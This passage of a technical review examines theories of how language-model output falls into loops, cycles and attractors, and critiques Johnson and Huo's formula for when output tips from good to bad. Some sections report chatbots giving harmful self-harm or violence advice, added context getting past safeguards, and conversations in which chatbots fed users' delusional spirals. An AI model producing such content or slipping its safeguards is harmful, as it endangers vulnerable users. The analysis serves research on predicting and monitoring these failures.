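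They describe two ways in which such errors can cause loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the proofs in the training data continue with the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to restate something 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, so the model gives it the full 30%. If the model can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it divides the 70% among all five, so each gets 14%. Greedy decoding then goes back every time, even though the correct step is more common in the training data. In general, with probability p of going back and n steps that look alike, the model gets stuck when p is greater than (1 − p)/n. For p = 0.3, three such steps are enough.

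Pipis and colleagues created this situation in an artificial task in which a small transformer had to follow the correct one of five branches in a graph to reach a goal. Under greedy decoding, it mostly moved back and forth between the start and the fork, and it reached the goal in only 5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When they shortened the branches, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

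The other mechanism can cause loops without a difficult step. In a second version of the task, all five branches were equally good guesses, and the model only had to try another one after each failure. It learned to give them nearly equal probabilities, but the small errors in those probabilities persisted between visits to the fork. Its first choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same dead end. Its second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time. The model can't have been only copying its earlier moves, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice. Training on examples that slightly favoured untried branches eliminated these loops.

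The experiments also show how self-reinforcement can come from the data. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of going back rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed about the same. (Pipis and colleagues had to retrain these networks after a reader found an error in the original runs, but their main conclusions held.)

This account comes closer than the others to predicting which prompts will loop. In the artificial task, the formula gives the condition for a loop before anyone runs the model. In real models, nobody can count the steps that look alike, but the theory still implies that hard problems should cause more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the competition problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then measured looping at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the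 hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Most of the other models followed the same pattern, but Phi-4-reasoning did not. The ranking requires running the same model many times on the same problems, which is a lot of computation for a rough forecast.

The results are also evidence against the idea that transformers are unstable in general. Reasoning models built on the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families looped heavily, while chat versions barely looped, even though Pipis and colleagues used a looser definition of a loop for the chat models. The two groups had much the same architecture and differed mainly in their training.

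### Tiny changes and sudden divergence

*Chaos in reason* looks for chaos in the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looped in 76% of responses. Small differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system, whereas a stable loop would make them shrink. The researchers changed a prompt's vectors very slightly, generated text by greedy decoding, and compared it with the original output.

In about 90% of cases, both versions produced the same tokens at first, and their internal vectors sometimes moved closer together. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly separated. If two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, say 0.401 and 0.399, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on a different text. Because the separation comes in jumps, the researchers couldn't obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent, the usual measure of exponential growth,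 so "chaos" is a looser description here than in physics.

To see what carries the disturbance forward, they limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token attended only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very small windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they didn't diverge, because identical new tokens filled the window before the disturbance had changed any of them. With large windows, the disturbed prompt stayed in the window and the texts diverged after a delay.

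The experiment shows that attention carries small differences in the prompt into the later text. It doesn't link those differences to loops or wrong answers, and it gives no way to calculate from a new prompt when the first different token will appear. It tracked generated text in only one model.

### Paraphrases that alternate

So far, each step has added one token. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead treated a complete text as the state and each paraphrase as a step. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In each round, the model received only the previous version and produced ten candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one.

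The sentences soon began to alternate between two forms. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons between all pairs of rounds confirmed the alternation, since versions from odd rounds resembled each other, as did versions from even rounds.

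The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four models or four prompts, and when they raised the temperature, until the text became nonsense. Replacing 5% of each text with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Choosing one of the ten candidates at random also weakened the cycles, so part of the effect came from always keeping the most probable one.

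Induction heads can't be copying the version from two rounds earlier, because it is no longer in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that a paraphrase must keep the meaning and change the wording, and the version from two rounds earlier does both. Wang and colleagues reasoned that any task whose output can easily be turned back into its input should produce similar cycles. They tested four more tasks: translation back and forth, polishing, clarification and making informal text formal. All four produced cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87. When they required each paraphrase to differ from the last two versions, the cycle grew to three steps, as the same reasoning implies.

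These predictions about kinds of task succeeded without any knowledge of the models' weights. The theory doesn't predict which two wordings a sentence will end up with, or why Llama3-70B cycles less than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Models in conversation with themselves

Two copies of one model can also settle into a pattern when they talk to each other. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The copies had no set topic, and *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes their instructions as minimal and open-ended.

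*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in other developers' models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and in Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four reached the spiritual or symbolic stage in the first half of a conversation and stayed there, though some other dialogues never reached it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge and had to assign each conversation to one of six predefined stages, which makes the results easy to compare but could hide endings that don't fit any of them.

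Ko and Geiping mention one proposed explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If the tone grew by 10% per turn, it would be 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This idea accounts for why an already positive tone becomes more positive, but nobody used it before the conversations took place to predict the theme or which models would reach it.

Ko and Geiping's debates on controversial topics suggest that such end states are partly predictable once the models have been observed. Each model still ended up in its own characteristic region when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones. When they paired different models, the debates moved between the regions each model reached with a copy of itself, but the two sides did not move equally. Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation,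 while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A developer could therefore roughly predict how a mixed pair will behave by running each model against itself, but no theory yet predicts those end regions without trial runs.

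## A formula for when output turns from good to bad

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have made the most explicit attempt to forecast a failure from the prompt alone. Their formula gives the tipping point n*, the number of good outputs a model produces before its first bad one. The formula is exact for a single, heavily simplified attention head. The evidence that it works in real language models is much weaker, and most of it concerns the easier question of whether bad output comes immediately or later.

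### One attention head and three vectors

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) sort everything a model reads or writes into a few kinds of content and represent each kind with one vector. A is a neutral prompt, B is good output and D is bad output. For example, if the prompt asks about the shape of the Earth, B could stand for "round" and D for "flat". Each output can be a word, a phrase or a sentence.

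The attention head's query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and the model has no skip connection, normalization or MLP. At each step, the head uses the last item as its query and averages all the items so far using the usual attention weights. It then outputs B or D, whichever has the larger inner product with that average.

Suppose the head has already produced n copies of B after the prompt. The last item is B, so the prompt has a weight proportional to exp(A·B/T) and each copy of B has a weight proportional to exp(B·B/T). T is an effective temperature, the reciprocal of β. The average therefore points in the direction of

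exp(A·B/T) A + n exp(B·B/T) B

The next output is D if this vector has a larger inner product with D than with B, which means that

exp(A·B/T)(A·D − A·B) + n exp(B·B/T)(B·D − B·B) > 0

If the prompt favours B, the first term is negative. If B·D is larger than B·B, every further copy of B adds the same positive amount, and the sum eventually passes zero. Solving for n gives

n* = (A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B) × exp((A·B − B·B)/T)

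and the number of good outputs is this value rounded up. The first factor compares how strongly the prompt favours B with how strongly each copy of B favours D. For a prompt with several items, the formula adds up their contributions.

If the prompt favours D, the head produces D immediately and n* is zero. If the prompt favours B and B·D is smaller than B·B, each copy of B makes another copy more likely, and the head never switches to D.

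### A worked example

Take A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and T = 1. The inner products are A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72, so

n* = 0.11/0.08 × exp(−0.32) ≈ 0.998

The head should therefore produce one B and then switch to D. At the first step, the average is just A, and B scores higher than D, 0.32 to 0.21. The prompt then gets 42% of the attention and the new B gets 58%. This moves the average to about (0.632, −0.126), where D scores slightly higher than B, 0.50546 to 0.50538. After that, D keeps the higher score because D·D is 1.06, so each new D adds a lot to D's score.

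The prompt's second coordinate is negative and D's is positive, so the prompt holds D back. As copies of B accumulate, the prompt gets a smaller share of the attention and this restraint weakens. Moving A to (0.4, −0.5) strengthens it and raises n* to 1.91, so the head produces two Bs. The same formula gives the effect of adding other content C:

| Prompt | n* before rounding | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|
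| A = (0.4, −0.3) | 0.998 | 1 |
| A = (0.4, −0.301) | 1.003 | 2 |
| A = (0.4, −0.5) | 1.91 | 2 |
| The original A twice | 1.997 | 2 |
| The original A twice and C = (0.2, 0.2) twice | 0.14 | 1 |
| The original A twice and C = (−0.2, −0.2) twice | 3.3 | 4 |

The switch happens earlier when content points toward D and later when it points away from D. Content at right angles to both B and D has no effect. Johnson has applied this reasoning to polite prompts, since words such as "please" also add vectors to the context.

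The first two rows show that a change of 0.001 in one coordinate can add one output. The formula also allows only B and D as outputs. With A = (0.4, −0.5), A·A is 0.41, which is larger than A·B, so if the head could also output A, it would repeat the prompt forever.

### Why the bad vector has to be longer

A delayed switch requires B·D to be larger than B·B, which is possible only if D is longer than B. In the example, D has length 1.03 and B has length 0.8. If all vectors had length one, B·B would be 1 and B·D would be smaller, so a head that began with B would never switch away from it.

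This causes a problem when Johnson and Huo apply the formula to trained models in *Competition for attention*. They calculate n* from vectors scaled to length one, which makes B·D − B·B negative. The formula then gives a positive n* only if the prompt already favours D. But according to the derivation, such a prompt produces D immediately.

Their main example of a delay has this problem. For the question "Are vaccines dangerous?", GPT-2's scaled prompt vector was closer to D than to B, and the formula gave n* = 4. GPT-2 did write safe content before harmful content, but the derivation implies from the same measurements that the output should be harmful from the first step.

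Unscaled vectors allow D to be longer than B, but they make the exponential extremely large or close to zero. Inner products in GPT-2 are between about 100,000 and a million, and T is 8. If A·B and B·B differ by 1,000, the exponent is 125 or −125, and exp(125) has 55 digits. A positive n* will then usually round up to 1 or be enormous. The worked example avoids this only because its vectors are short.

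*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) uses unscaled vectors and correctly states the conditions for an immediate switch, a delayed switch and no switch. Its test on real models checks only whether the switch is immediate or delayed, not the predicted number of good outputs.

### From one layer to many

Real models have many layers, which the first versions of the theory treated only loosely. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, expected a multilayer model's likelihood of tipping to be only "very crudely similar" to a single head's. In 2026, Huo and Johnson derived a version of the theory for any number of layers.

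This version keeps the skip connections and follows how much of the prompt's vector reaches the last position. If the prompt's share there is m and the rest comes from copies of B, the vector is proportional to mA + (1 − m)B. The output switches to D when m falls below

m* = B·(D − B) / ((A − B)·(B − D))

In the worked example, m* is 0.08/0.19, or about 0.4211. With one layer and no skip connection, the prompt's share after one B is 0.4207, just below m*, so the output switches at the same point as before.

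With more layers, m comes from multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers in order. Each layer brings some of the prompt's vector to every later position, so adding layers delays the switch. In Huo and Johnson's calculations, the delay levels off, and about five layers give nearly the same result as 20.

The threshold for m is simple, but finding the number of outputs at which m crosses it requires calculating the attention weights at every layer for each possible length. This version also leaves out normalization, the MLP and positional encoding, has one head per layer, and sets all the learned matrices to the identity. Huo and Johnson give a more general equation that includes several heads and their learned value matrices. It is exact for a network made only of attention and skip connections, but it needs the attention weights from a completed pass, so it can explain an output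 but not forecast it.

To check whether the missing parts matter, Johnson and Huo ran their toy vectors through a complete transformer block with ten heads, normalization, skip connections and an MLP. All 50 runs, each with different random weights, produced D within 12 steps, and 40 did so at step 5, compared with step 4 for the head alone.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the block was nearly a copy of the original head. Its query, key and value matrices picked out copies of the toy vectors, with random noise of about 0.009 per entry. Training can produce very different matrices. Even in this setting, adding only the skip connection moved the switch to step 2, and then adding normalization moved it back.

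Huo and Johnson also removed the MLP from GPT-2, and then normalization, and found that its output still became repetitive. They conclude that attention is sufficient for tipping. But a trained network without these parts no longer works as a language model. Repetition is a likely result of such damage, so the experiment provides little evidence about when an intact model turns from good content to bad.

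### Tests on seven models

To find B and D in a trained model, Johnson and Huo write six example phrases for good content and six for bad. They run each phrase through the model, average its token vectors at the next-to-last layer, and then average the six results in each set. For the prompt, they average the token vectors at the same layer. The main test used the questions "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", with a question about the capital of France as a control.

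The first round used two models each from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson and Huo report that the theory correctly predicted the direction, toward good or bad output, for every prompt clearly away from the boundary between the two. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026, PNAS Nexus) reports correct predictions for six models in 94% of "non-ambiguous cases". In the fusion–fission paper, Johnson and Huo added a 12-billion-parameter model, Pythia-12B. The theory correctly predicted the timing class (immediate or delayed) in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 when two cases close to the boundary are excluded.

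Huo and Johnson compare the 19 correct cases out of 21 with tossing a coin, which would do at least as well about once in 9,000 attempts. But a coin is too weak a baseline if one outcome is much more common than the other, and they list class imbalance among their caveats. If 15 of the 21 cases were immediate, for example, a forecaster who always said "immediate" would be right about 71% of the time. At that rate, the probability of getting 19 or more right by chance would be about 0.04, if the cases were independent.

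The cases are not independent, however, because they all come from three questions and use the same sets of phrases. If a set of phrases happens to suit one question, it can produce up to seven correct predictions. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that models in the same family also learned from the same text.

The procedure also begins by letting the model write one token, which becomes part of the input to the prediction. For a fair comparison, any competing method should get that token too. For example, people could guess the rest of the answer from the question and the answer's first token.

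Another difficulty is that the prediction and the outcome in the main test both come from the model's vectors. Huo and Johnson say they timed the change from the first position where the hidden state counted as bad. Because the two measurements are closely related, some agreement is expected whatever the text contains.

A separate audit of the six smaller models is more informative because it classified the generated sentences by their meaning. It agreed with the theory's token-level classification in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements were false alarms caused by negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares nearly all its words with "The Earth is flat", so the two sentences have similar vectors. Johnson and Huo describe this as a known limitation of defining good and bad content by phrases. The limitation is serious for a safety monitor, which would have to distinguish a false claim from its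 denial.

### How stable the sign is

The prediction of an immediate switch depends on whether A·(D − B) is positive. To compare models, Johnson and Huo divided this number by the largest inner product among the vectors for each prompt. The results for the first six models were:

| Question | Models with a positive value | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | 6 of 6 | 0.017 to 0.031 |
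| Are vaccines dangerous? | 6 of 6 | 0.010 to 0.040 |
| Is it fun to hurt people? | 3 of 6 | −0.006 to 0.020 |
| What is the capital of France? | Indeterminate | −0.005 to 0.011 |

If each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of all six matching would be about 0.03. For most individual models and questions, however, the uncertainty range from the choice of phrases included zero. The highest value for the control question was also slightly above the lowest value for vaccines, so no single cutoff could separate the two questions in every model.

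Shared wording may explain much of the consistency. "Is the Earth flat?" shares the word "flat" with "The Earth is flat" but not with "The Earth is round". A simple baseline could count such words without running a model. Asking "Is the Earth round?" would help separate the explanations. If the sign reverses but the model still gives the same wrong answer, the sign reflects the wording of the question.

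Johnson and Huo made two checks that favour their interpretation. They obtained the same signs with a second program and different phrases, so the result doesn't depend on one set of phrases. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, so the result involves something the model computes after that layer. But these checks don't rule out the simpler explanation, because vectors at later layers still carry information about a question's wording.

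There is very little evidence on the value of n*. For GPT-2 and the flat-Earth question, the formula gave 1 and the observed value was 0, which was within the margin of error. For the capital of France, the margin ran from −4 to 4. A convincing test would need many prompts with delayed failures, and would have to show that texts that failed later had longer predicted delays.

### A classifier without a threshold

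The rule for an immediate switch has a familiar form in statistics. If C is the average vector of the text so far, the rule predicts bad output when

C·(D − B) > 0

A difference-of-means classifier also averages the labelled examples of each class and measures how far a new case lies along the line between the two averages. It normally compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is halfway between the averages, the classifier chooses whichever average is closer to C, which is the same as requiring

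C·(D − B) > (D·D − B·B)/2

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.21. The prompt A scores −0.11, so both rules classify it as good. B, the average of the good examples, scores 0.08, so the rule without a threshold misclassifies it as bad, while the halfway threshold would classify it correctly. The formula for delayed tipping depends on this misclassification because it requires B·D to be larger than B·B.

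In its last step, a model does compare inner products without such a threshold, when it scores the final vector against each token's output vector. But Johnson and Huo's B and D are averages of internal vectors from example phrases, not output vectors. Nothing in the architecture makes a model choose between these averages, so the rule needs separate evidence.

Huo and Johnson reply that their quantity is a "prescribed geometric projection rather than a trained classifier", and that it measures when a moving state crosses a boundary. Johnson and Huo add that their method, unlike linear probes (classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors), doesn't need retraining for each model and subject. But each subject does need new example phrases, and someone has to run them through each model to find B and D. The twelve phrases are labelled examples, and averaging them is all the training a difference-of-means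 classifier requires.

The claim that the state moves would set the theory apart if it predicted how long a model stays on the good side. So far, the main test has only checked which side the state is on after one generated token. Johnson and Huo chose the phrases without using the test outputs, so the test is closer to a forecast than a classifier fitted to those outputs would be. It still needs to be compared with ordinary classifiers trained on the same phrases.

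Johnson and Huo compared their direction in Pythia-12B with a "refusal direction", which other researchers have linked to a model's refusal of harmful requests. The cosine similarity was 0.04 for the capital of France and between 0.38 and 0.65 for the loaded questions. Two random directions in Pythia-12B's 5,120-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The two directions are therefore different but substantially related on the questions that matter for safety.

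### Changes across layers and temperatures

Johnson and Huo also argue that the difference between good and bad content builds up as text passes through a model's layers. In Pythia-12B, C·(D − B) for the flat-Earth question was slightly negative in the first few layers and then grew to 405 times its early size. They report growth of 327 to 405 times for the three loaded questions and only 25 times for the prompt about the capital of France. In their PNAS Nexus paper, they report growth of up to 617 times in the models they examined.

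Part of this growth may come from the vectors getting longer. If every vector becomes 20 times as long without changing direction, every inner product becomes 400 times as large. The starting values were also close to zero, and dividing by a very small number gives a large and unstable ratio. The difference between the loaded questions and the control is more interesting, but there was only one control question, so the difference could come from the particular phrases.

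In the fusion–fission paper, Johnson and Huo also derive an equation for how x = C·(D − B) changes from one step to the next:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + λxₙ(1 − ρxₙ) + noise

λ sets the strength of the push and ρ limits it. Without noise, x can settle at 1/ρ if λ is between 0 and 2. Just above 2, x begins to alternate between two values. Depending on λ, the equation can produce steady output, cycles or irregular switching.

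Johnson and Huo looked for these patterns by raising the decoding temperature and sorting the output into seven types. Pythia-12B went from frozen output through two intermediate types to noise, as most theories of sampling predict. Llama-3.1-70B was less regular. Its output was frozen at temperatures of about 0.3 to 0.4 but more varied just below and above that range.

The paper attributes this irregular order to the effect of noise on the equation. But chance could produce the same order if each type was based on only a few samples. A stronger test would measure λ and ρ in a model and use them to predict the temperatures at which its output changes type.

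### The Stanford chat corpus

Johnson and Huo's largest data set comes from a Stanford study of "delusional spirals". It contains conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 assistant turns from 3,278 of these conversations. They used an extension of the formula to predict that earlier bad content would matter more than the length of the conversation, that a bad message from the user would be a strong trigger, and that bad assistant turns would tend to persist.

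For the first two predictions, they estimated how several features of a conversation affect the odds that the next assistant turn is bad:

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was bad | 4.7 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| User's previous message was bad | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a probability of 10% to about 34%. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

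The features and the outcomes both come from labels that the Stanford researchers attached to messages. The analysis uses no internal vectors from any chatbot, so it can't test whether C·(D − B) or attention caused the bad turns. Johnson and Huo acknowledge this and describe the analysis as a test of the theory's behavioural consequences. They also argue that no competing account predicts the same order of effects.

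A simple competing explanation is that conversations differ from the start and stay different. Suppose 40% of assistant turns are bad in half of all conversations and 5% are bad in the other half, with each turn independent of those before it. Late in a conversation, the share of earlier bad turns indicates which kind it is. A bad next turn is eight times as likely in the first kind as in the second, even though no conversation ever tips from good to bad and length has no effect. If assistants also tend to respond badly to bad user messages, this explanation reproduces all three rows of the table.

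The subject of the conversation or the user's state could easily create such lasting differences. The statistical model groups the data by participant, which helps correct the error margins for similarities within each group. But this doesn't remove differences between conversations, and such margins are often too narrow with as few as 19 groups. The order of the odds ratios also depends on their units, because ratios for a share, a yes-or-no event and a length aren't directly comparable.

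This objection is weaker against the evidence for persistence. Johnson and Huo shuffled the labels within each conversation, keeping the order of user and assistant turns, which preserved the differences between conversations. The correlation between one assistant turn and the next was 0.09 in the real data and about −0.07 in the shuffled data, so bad turns do cluster within conversations. But they would also cluster without a tipping point if people discussed a harmful subject for several turns and then moved on.

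The finding about length also fits poorly with the original formula. When the switch is delayed, each earlier B brings it one output closer, because it counts toward n* just as a new B does. In the worked example, each earlier D brings it 4.6 outputs closer. Among conversations with the same share of bad content, longer ones should therefore be closer to tipping or have already tipped. In the Stanford data, however, length made almost no difference.

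Johnson and Huo say they posted the formula and its predictions in April 2025, 11 months before the Stanford corpus appeared. The April paper's abstract describes a model that tips in the middle of a response, and mentions predictions about the effects of prompts and training. It doesn't mention the effect of earlier bad turns compared with conversation length, a bad user message as a trigger, or persistence across turns. The formula implies that adding bad content to a prompt can bring tipping closer. That is a reasonable basis for the first prediction, but it is far from stating the three results and their order in advance.

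### Studies of harmful chatbot advice

Johnson and Huo also compare their theory with two studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In the first, the group sent each of 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times and found harmful content in 53% of the responses. The rate was 44% for self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders. Johnson and Huo match four features of the results to parts of their formula: the rate varied by subject, added context could get past safeguards, harmful content escalated, and the same prompt could produce different answers.

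These comparisons are qualitative. Johnson and Huo note that nobody outside OpenAI can measure ChatGPT-4o's internal vectors, so they could not calculate any of the rates from the formula. Many other theories would also predict that some subjects are riskier than others, or that sampling produces different answers. Johnson and Huo call the four matches a "non-trivial test", but they don't say what result would have counted against the theory.

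Johnson and Huo calculated the sign of A·(D − B) for eight prompts from the study's case studies, using Pythia-12B instead of ChatGPT. The sign was correct for all eight, and they compare this with the 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right by tossing a coin. But the study used these cases to illustrate dangerous advice, so if all eight outcomes were harmful, always predicting "harmful" would also have been right every time.

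The second study gave ten chatbots increasingly explicit requests for help with violent attacks. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo suggest that each request adds context that pushes the model toward D and that alignment training changes the positions of B and D. This is possible, but the theory can accommodate both 31% and 100% after the fact, so it can't explain the difference without measurements from these chatbots.

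### An outside test of the spin model

The tipping formula developed from Huo and Johnson's earlier description of tokens as spins, the small magnets in physical models of magnetism. In that description, an attention head's output acts like a magnetic field, and the tokens best aligned with it are the most likely to come next. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) tested this idea on the smallest GPT-2 model.

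The researchers wrote 20 prompts that each had a right and a wrong continuation, such as "Berlin" and "Rome" for the capital of Germany. For each of the model's 144 heads, they calculated how much better the head's output aligned with the right token than with the wrong one. They then correlated this difference with the full model's preference across the prompts. The strongest correlation for any head was about −0.70.

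The theory predicts a positive correlation, since better alignment should make a token more likely. Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret the negative correlation as a sign that this head counteracts the rest of the model. That could be true, but they selected the head because its correlation was strong. The probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance is about 0.0007 for one head chosen in advance, but about 0.1 for the strongest of 144 heads, so the result is not good evidence for either interpretation.

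They then removed the head while GPT-2 processed "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". Before the removal, GPT-2 preferred "omnivores" to "herbivores", with a score difference of −0.85. If the head had been pushing GPT-2 away from the right answer, removing it should have helped, but the difference fell slightly, to −0.88. Removing a control head that had shown little correlation lowered it much more, to −1.72.

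Bhattacharjee and Lee write in their abstract that such removals confirm a causal link. But in the body of the paper, they describe the first effect as minimal and conclude that a model's behaviour depends on many heads working together. That conclusion fits their results better than the claim in the abstract.

Their calculation also leaves out much of what happens in the network. It feeds the original token vectors into every head, although earlier layers have already changed them by the time text reaches this one. In the Germany example, the head's internal vectors favoured "Berlin", but its learned output matrix reversed the preference. The tipping formula sets the learned matrices to the identity, so it would miss this reversal.

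Huo and Johnson cite this study as an example of independent physics work that has taken up their single-head model. It shows that other physicists have taken the model seriously, but it provides little support for the model. It also doesn't test the tipping formula, because it covers only the next token and not when a longer output changes from good to bad.

### Replies and reception

Johnson and Huo describe the theory as a simplification. In the PNAS Nexus paper, they compare it to a paper plane, which can't capture all the details of modern aviation. Huo and Johnson write that it doesn't describe every way a language model can fail. Hunter (2025), in *The physics of AI hallucination*, quotes Johnson: "We're not saying this explains everything about these models."

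These are reasonable defences of a simple model that explains how a gradual change in context could cause a sudden change in output. But they don't justify calling the formula a forecast for chatbots, because a forecast has to be accurate even if the theory behind it is simple.

It is also hard to define good and bad content in advance. According to PSW Science's *The 2,523rd Meeting of the Society* (2025), the minutes of a lecture by Johnson, a listener asked how to set the two vectors. Johnson answered that the challenge is deciding what counts as good and bad, which he thought was easy for the shape of the Earth or tax compliance but much less clear for mental health advice. Fabrication is also difficult to handle because an invented court case can look just like a real one. Someone would have to find phrases whose vectors distinguish the two before using the formula.

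Johnson and Huo also propose a remedy called gap cooling, which widens the gap between the two leading candidates when it becomes too small. They report that it improved results on a simple GPT-2 benchmark. Widening the gap makes sampling less likely to choose the second candidate. But the theory assumes greedy decoding, which always chooses the leading candidate, so gap cooling would not prevent the switch that the formula describes.

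Outside commentators have reacted differently to the work. Townsend, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, called it promising but still theory. He quoted John Allen, an executive at the security company Darktrace, who said organizations shouldn't expect immediate practical applications. Legal Tech Monitor's *Understanding AI Hallucinations* (2026) treats it as a finding that output changes from reliable to fabricated "at a calculable step", and says this step comes when lawyers ask about new and unsettled questions.

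Lawyers have good reason to check answers to such questions more carefully, but that reason doesn't come from the tests of the formula. None of the three questions in the main test was about law, and the formula has no term for the amount of training data on a subject. No one has shown that the formula can calculate the step at which a legal assistant will invent a case.

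## Fabrication as capture by an attractor

Johnson and Huo's formula is meant to predict when a model's output turns bad. Other theories treat fabrication as a basin of attraction. Once the model's internal state enters the basin, later computation pulls it further in, and the model writes fluent text that has little to do with the prompt. Zhang and Dong proposed a general theory of this kind in *Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory* (2025) and suggested applying it to fabrication. But they tested it on the fluency, grammar and coherence of continuations of a single prompt, "The future of AI is". Three studies from March and April 2026 examined false output directly.

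### A default state that traps

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, run a model on 1,000 contexts that contain almost no information, such as an empty string, "The" or "Hello", and average the model's vectors at each layer. The average is that layer's reference state, and the hallucination basin is a ball around it. A state inside the ball should stay inside through the later layers and lead to the same output whatever the prompt was.

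This requires layers that contract. A layer contracts if, for some α below 1, it maps every state in the ball to a state at most α times as far from the next reference state as the original was from the current one. After k such layers, at most αᵏ of the original distance is left, which is 11% for α = 0.8 and ten layers. This trapping theorem is correct, but it follows simply from applying the contraction assumption at each layer. The hard part is showing that trained layers contract near the reference state.

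Cherukuri and Varshney argue that on an uninformative prompt, attention spreads almost evenly and brings in little that is specific to the prompt. They then bound the stretching in one layer by

α = N(1 + A + F)

where N, A and F are the most that normalization, attention and the MLP can stretch a difference. They assume that N is below 1 and conclude that α is also below 1 if the ball is small enough. This doesn't follow. If N is 0.9 and A and F are both 0.1, α is 1.08, and shrinking the ball need not change any of these numbers. The formula also puts normalization after the layer has added its output to the residual stream, which isn't how the Llama models they tested work.

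Another lemma, meant to show that true statements stay out of the basin, is false. The claim is that if the average distance of their states from the reference state is at least ρ, at most a share r/ρ of them can lie within a distance r of it. But if half of the states are at the reference state and half are at distance 2ρ, the average distance is ρ and half of them are within r, however small r is. The case for the theory therefore rests on its measurements.

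### Single answers, summaries and misconceptions

The main prediction is that the geometry depends on the task. When a question has only one right answer and the model doesn't know it, the false states should collapse toward the reference state and separate clearly from the true ones. A summary can be right in many ways, so true and false states should both spread out and overlap. With common misconceptions, a model recalls the false belief as confidently as a true one, so the states should overlap too.

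Cherukuri and Varshney also state this as a theorem about how widely the two kinds of states vary:

variance of true states / variance of false states ≥ C log(number of valid answers + 1)

The theorem's lower bound rises with the number of valid answers, but the measured ratios fall, as the informal argument predicts. They are 1.8 to 10 for single-answer questions, 1.2 to 1.4 for misconceptions, and 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries. The theorem can still hold if C is small enough. If an article has 1,000 valid summaries, the ratio of 1.01 for Gemma-2B requires C to be about 0.1 or less (with logarithms to base 2, as in the proof). For single-answer questions, the theorem then guarantees only a ratio above 0.1, which doesn't help explain a ratio of 10.

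To test how well the states separate, they averaged the final-token vectors of labelled true and false examples and scored new examples by their distances from the two averages. These are the AUROC values at the best layer for each model:

| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue | FEVER | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
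| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | – | – | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | – | – | – | 0.94 |

Results from the four small models broadly fit the prediction. Questions from HaluEval and MuSiQue separate better than summaries or TruthfulQA, which is about misconceptions. FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, is an exception. Cherukuri and Varshney count it as a single-answer task, but its scores are no better than TruthfulQA's.

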